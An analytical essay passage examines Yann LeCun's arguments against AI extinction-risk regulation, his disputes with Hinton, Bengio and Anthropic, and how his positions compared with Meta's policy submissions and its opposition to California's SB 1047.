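Hinton was replying to Andrew Ng, who had told an Australian newspaper that large companies were creating fear of extinction to avoid competing with open source. Hinton cited his own resignation from Google as evidence against this and sarcastically suggested that people should "open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer". LeCun replied that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to restrict access to AI research. Elsewhere he rejected the nuclear comparison, arguing that bombs are meant to destroy cities, while AI is meant to amplify human intelligence. That distinction is fair, but a tool with a good purpose can still be dangerous, and Hinton's joke was about giving dangerous things to everyone.

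Bengio had argued with LeCun on Facebook earlier in October, after LeCun called on experts who did not believe in the extinction risk to speak up. According to The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is*, Bengio feared that rapid progress would soon produce overpowered systems, which would be disastrous in the hands of bad actors.

### Effects and motives

In his posts, LeCun claims that strict rules would concentrate power and that company heads exaggerate the danger in order to get those rules. Whether the company heads are sincere doesn't settle whether the rules would entrench a monopoly or whether the danger is real.

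His claim about motives is less well supported, and he was inconsistent about it. On 31 October he wrote that at least one big technology company was "not lying about AI existential risk", which implied that others were. In another post that autumn he accused Hassabis, Amodei and Altman of scaring governments, but said he knew that Hassabis, at least, was sincere.

The companies had an incentive. In a memo that leaked earlier in 2023, somebody at Google described open models as faster, more customisable and, for their size, more capable than the company's own. The memo shows that people inside a closed laboratory saw open models as a threat to the business, but not that they invented a danger in response. A commenter on the forum essay *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech* thought that Altman's conduct fitted the theory, since he had talked up extinction while it attracted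 support and played it down later, but doubted that the theory was true of most people who worry about the risk. Hinton's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, but it has no bearing on Altman's sincerity.

Supporters of open models also have interests, so if self-interest discredits Altman's argument, it discredits theirs too. Techdirt carried an account of executives who feared restrictions would hurt their companies, some of which made open models or sold hardware to firms that used them. The executives quietly built a case that open models were good for the world and for American innovation.

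The claim about effects needs no mind-reading, and it is stronger. Whether the concentration would be worse than the danger depends on how much a rule reduces the chance of extinction, how much it increases the chance of lasting control by a few firms, and how bad such control would be. Call these *p*, *q* and *C*, with *C* measured as a fraction of the badness of extinction. On these two counts alone, the rule is worth having if

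*p* > *q* × *C*

Suppose that licensing lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point and raises the risk of lasting control by twenty. If such control is a hundredth as bad as extinction, the added risk is equivalent to 0.2 percentage points of extinction risk, and the rule is worthwhile. If it is a tenth as bad, the added risk is equivalent to two points, and the rule does more harm than good. LeCun sets *p* at practically zero, so for him almost any concentration of power is too much. His second argument therefore depends more on the first than it seems to. It can persuade people who take extinction seriously, but only if they think that licences would do little to prevent it or that concentrated control would be very bad.

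### The dispute with Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers, probably a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its Claude model in a large cyberattack with little human involvement. The targets included technology companies, banks and government agencies. After Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher AI regulation, LeCun told him in a post, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*). He accused those people of using "dubious studies" to get open models "regulated out of existence".

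Others criticised the report too. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted a complaint that Anthropic had dwelt on what its AI could do for intruders. But Claude is a closed model, so the attack weakens the claim that closed models are safe and supports the Mozilla signatories' point that criminals abuse proprietary systems too. It also supports the signatories' opponents, because Anthropic noticed the attackers and intervened, and the developer of a downloaded model could have done neither.

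The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) also reported a remark attributed to Amodei, that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". The remark is hearsay, since the man who repeated it had heard it from other people.

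In June 2026 the Trump administration itself used an export-control order to freeze access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after their release. Officials feared that China would use Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), and nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision. Access was back by early July.

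LeCun sided with Anthropic, or at least with its customers, over the block on foreign users. At the VivaTech fair in Paris he compared it to a ban on the printing press, which had let everyone read the Bible. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, as Kitson reported in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). The episode is better evidence for his claim about the effects of regulation than anything he cited in 2023. People outside the United States lost a tool because one government gave an order to one company, and such an order could not have deleted an open model from their computers. The episode supports his claim about motives less well, because the regulators acted against Anthropic, the firm he had accused of capturing them.

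LeCun made his sharpest attack on Amodei on 22 November 2026. He wrote that Amodei, to stay in control, had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism", according to Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*.

LeCun was answering a video of Amodei's 2023 testimony to Congress. Amodei had explained that a company can monitor and correct a model it hosts, but that once it releases the weights, the model is "entirely out of your hands". This is true of every open model, including Meta's. LeCun disputes how much harm follows from this. He told the UN audience that the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and recipes for biological weapons were "very widely overstated".

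Anthropic denies the charge. In July 2026 Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. As Faisal explains, Anthropic wants compulsory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed, and tighter controls on chip exports to China and on copying a model by training on its outputs. That month Hassabis made a similar proposal for a US-led watchdog with rules covering every frontier model, open or closed. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted open-source representatives on its board and regular updates to the benchmarks used to decide which models count as frontier models.

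LeCun's accusation goes further than Anthropic's stated policy, which is compulsory testing rather than a ban. But testing could still effectively ban the most capable open models. Suppose two models, one closed and one open, can both help an attacker break into a power station. The closed one might pass because its developer blocks such requests and watches for abuse, while the open one would fail because users can remove its safeguards. LeCun would see the rule as favouring Anthropic, and Amodei would see it as reflecting a real difference in danger.

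Such a rule would also have to reach developers abroad. According to Fortune, one cybersecurity research firm judged in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had equalled the capabilities of Mythos. An American regulator could forbid American companies to use a Chinese open model, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

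## How closely LeCun's position matched Meta's

Meta opposed many of the rules that LeCun opposed, but it did not always give the same reasons. Its main public voice on policy in 2023 was Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister.

### Extinction

Clegg went on BBC radio on 19 July 2023, the day after Meta released Llama 2. He said that many warnings of existential threats concerned "models that don't currently exist", and that the ones Meta was giving away were in many ways "quite stupid". He compared them to giant auto-fill tools that guess the next word, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually...*

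LeCun also has a low opinion of language models, and a month earlier he had dismissed the threat to humanity in stronger terms. But Clegg was talking about the models of 2023, and he did not make LeCun's central claim that a superintelligent machine would be safe. Clegg's argument is closer to Mitchell's in the Munk Debate. It loses force as models become more capable, while LeCun's still holds if engineers can build the controllable design he describes.

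The two men also defended open release differently. Wendy Hall, who co-chaired a British government review of AI, had compared Llama 2 to a template for building a nuclear bomb. According to The Independent's *Talk of AI dangers has 'run ahead of the technology'*, Clegg called this "complete hyperbole". He said companies were already releasing open models all the time and that 350 people had spent months stress-testing Meta's. LeCun based his own answer to the nuclear comparison on what bombs and AI are for. Clegg's answer is at least open to checking, since outsiders can download a model and run their own tests.

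Just before the Bletchley summit, Clegg sounded more like LeCun. He called the fear of AI a "moral panic" like earlier ones over video games, radio and the bicycle. He also complained of a "Dutch auction" in which people competed to describe the worst outcome, as Hogg (2023) reported in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*. The earlier panics show that people often fear new technology needlessly, but they aren't evidence about AI itself. Like LeCun, Clegg thought it was too early to regulate.

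### The Senate testimony

LeCun spoke for Meta most formally on 19 September 2023, before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. His written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), mentions neither extinction nor licensing, although Altman had proposed a licensing agency to other senators four months earlier. He began his case for open models with the words "At Meta, we believe".

The statement is much milder than his posts. He said the White House's voluntary commitments struck "a reasonable balance". These were promises about testing and security that Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had made that July. He welcomed work with regulators on transparency requirements and on standards for red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). He also denied that "every model can or should be open sourced".

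Six weeks later, LeCun complained in posts about "massive corporate lobbying" by rival laboratories and about fellow scientists' "doomsday scenarios", as O'Brien (2023) reported in *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*. The posts are consistent with the testimony, because a person can accept voluntary promises and common tests while rejecting licences. But his written statement did not include his view that the extinction argument was absurd, or his suspicion that rivals were exploiting it.

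One passage fits Meta's interests better than it fits LeCun's later argument. He wrote that an open model could become an industry standard, "rather than having dozens of companies building many different AI models". He also wanted the basic models to come from the United States so that they would "represent and share our values". In his 2026 speech at the United Nations, he called instead for many assistants, each adapted to local values. The two views are compatible if many countries adapt one common model. But a government that wants independence from American companies may not want a model built to spread American values.

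LeCun also told the committee that his work at Meta "does not involve developing products or policies". But he said in the same statement that he advised the company on AI strategy, which put him in a position to influence its policies.

### What Meta asked the government to do

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to study open models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments, and Meta replied in March 2024 with a 48-page submission that never mentions extinction.

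Meta proposed judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with older technology or closed models. Its example was phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails to steal passwords or install malware. By Meta's reasoning, an open model adds little risk here because criminals were phishing long before language models existed, and stronger login checks protect users whether a person or a model wrote the email.

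The method is reasonable, but its result depends on the baseline. If each new open model makes some attack 5% easier than the previous one did, no single release looks alarming, but after fifteen releases the attack is about twice as easy.

Meta conceded to its critics that it knew of no way to regain control of published weights from determined and capable people. It therefore assessed models before release and sometimes held them back. It had restricted Audiobox, which generates speech, to a small group of researchers because people might use it to impersonate others. It had also brought in outside experts to help test future models for chemical and biological dangers. LeCun has been more dismissive than Meta of the biological danger.

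When the NTIA asked which risks were most severe, Meta answered that the worst would be for the United States to restrict open models while other countries kept developing them. LeCun worries about concentrated power too, but mainly about a few companies controlling what everyone reads. Meta did make a version of his argument elsewhere in its submission, saying that open models stop any one company from capturing the basic technology and overcharging for it.

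Meta recommended that the government minimize restrictions on open models, fund the new US AI Safety Institute and help develop common tests. It advised against "hard law at this time" but asked for federal legislation to set consistent national standards. It wanted rules to focus on how people use AI, much as LeCun wanted governments to regulate products rather than research.

LeCun's position matched Meta's most closely on compute thresholds. Meta argued that computation was a poor guide to risk because a smaller model could be cheaply fine-tuned and might then be just as dangerous as a larger one. LeCun had rejected such thresholds the previous November.

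### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Californian state senator, introduced a safety bill that Meta and LeCun both fought. The final version, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Its main requirements were these:

- Before training such a model, the developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down.
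- The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.
- From 2026 the developer had to hire an outside auditor every year, and the state's attorney general could sue over violations.

The bill did not require a licence. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted this in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), its analysis of an earlier draft, as did Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in their *Letter to CA state leadership* (2024), which supported the bill. LeCun's objection to licensing therefore did not apply directly, though his objections to compute thresholds and liability did. The harms in the bill were far smaller than extinction, so a person could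 agree with LeCun about extinction and still support the bill.

Open models were especially difficult because the developer also had to consider copies and modified versions. Before releasing a covered model, Meta had to take into account whether users could easily strip out its safeguards. Someone else became the responsible developer only if they spent more than $10 million and used a large amount of computation to train the model further.

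Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, he said Meta shared Wiener's goals but objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", because nobody had agreed on the safety tests the bill would require. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reported Meta's other main argument, that developers would stop releasing open models because they feared being held responsible for everything people did with them.

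LeCun asked on social media that month whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He also wrote, "Meta will be fine, but AI start-ups will just die," according to *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024), which favours the bill.

LeCun and Meta both argued that start-ups depend on open models and would suffer if large companies stopped releasing them. Wiener answered that the bill "doesn't cover startups" and "doesn't ban open sourcing". That was true, but it did not address the fear that Meta would choose to stop releasing its models. The immediate danger to start-ups was small, however, because Meta's largest open model that summer, Llama 3.1, had taken about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. Start-ups would have kept the models they were using but might have lost access to later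 ones.

Sherman's complaint about missing tests was more specific than anything in these posts, and a legislator could have addressed it by delaying the duty until the tests existed. The prediction of an apocalypse and the assurance that Meta would be fine were LeCun's own. Meta could have afforded an auditor, but it warned in its letter that the bill would discourage the release of models like Llama, so it did have something to lose.

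The dispute also fits badly with LeCun's account of regulatory capture. Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Anthropic offered support only if Wiener changed it substantially. Companies that wanted safety rules to keep out competitors might have welcomed the bill. LeCun could reply that they wanted a federal licence, which would have protected them better than a state law about testing.

### The veto and LeCun's influence

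The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024), his statement raised concerns about targeting the largest models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. His argument is close to what Meta had told the NTIA about computation, and further from LeCun's prediction about start-ups. The similarity does not prove that Meta persuaded him. The AI Alliance, an industry group Meta had founded with IBM, had asked for a veto, but so had many others.

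Some companies' influence on the debate is easier to trace. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. She cited Meta's decision to withhold advanced models from Europe as a sign that companies might also withhold them from California. Anthropic had asked Wiener to drop a proposed state office called the Frontier Model Division, and he removed it from the final bill.

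LeCun's own effect is much harder to isolate. Wiener thanked critics from the open-source community for comments that led to amendments, and he changed the shutdown rule to clarify that it covered only models under the developer's control. LeCun was among the best-known of those critics, but many people had made the same complaint.

The votes do not show whether LeCun had an effect either. The state Senate passed an early version of the bill 32–1 in May, before LeCun's posts in June, and approved the final version 30–9. Between the two votes, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Lofgren all came out against the bill, so the extra opposition cannot be attributed to LeCun. In 2025 California enacted a lighter law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and sets up a way to report serious incidents.

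### Why openness suited Meta

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue" as it would for companies that sell access to closed models (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*). OpenAI charges customers to use its models, so it loses income if they switch to a free one. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and its advertisers keep paying when it gives a model away.

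Meta also benefits from other people's work on what it releases. It told the NTIA that developers had reported dozens of bugs in Llama 2 and suggested improvements, which helped Meta build the next version. More than 2,400 people had contributed to PyTorch, its free software for building AI models. Free models can also force rivals to lower their prices.

A rule that burdened open models more than closed ones would therefore have hurt Meta more than OpenAI. But Meta had never promised to release everything. In the same submission, it told the NTIA that releasing a model might not make business sense, and it cited estimates that training a model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years.

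### Company advocate or independent scientist

LeCun can reasonably be seen as Meta's advocate. He testified under its name, used its arguments about American leadership, and began campaigning against licensing in the year it released Llama. But he had rejected the extinction argument by 2019, well before Meta had a large language model to protect. He also kept calling such models a dead end while Meta was spending heavily on them, which a company spokesman would be unlikely to do.

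LeCun may also have influenced Meta. He founded its research laboratory and advised the company on strategy, so some of its enthusiasm for openness may have come from him. Because he already agreed with Meta, the company could send him to the Senate without needing to pressure him, so he may have been useful to it and still entirely sincere.

Events after 2024 give a better test, because Meta's position began to change. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". A year earlier he had called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", though he had also said in 2024 that a large jump in capability might make release unsafe. The change was therefore partial, but he was now treating more intelligent machines as a reason for caution, a possibility that Clegg had left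 open in 2023.

Meta continued to oppose state regulation of AI even as it grew more cautious about open models. In August and September 2025 it announced two political committees, with tens of millions of dollars to spend, to support state candidates who favoured lighter rules on AI. Its continued opposition suggests that protecting open release was never its only motive.

The best evidence that LeCun's views were his own is that he kept making the same argument after he left Meta at the end of 2025, at the United Nations, at VivaTech and in his attack on Amodei. If he had only been repeating Meta's line, he would have had little reason to continue once the company had softened it and he no longer worked there.

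LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is developing an alternative to language models, so he now has a financial reason to call them a dead end. His continued scepticism about them is therefore weak evidence that his views were independent of Meta's interests. His defence of open language models is stronger evidence, because AMI Labs does not depend on them as Meta's strategy once did. Still, a young laboratory gains from free access to other people's models and research, and it would suffer if governments limited the computation it could use.
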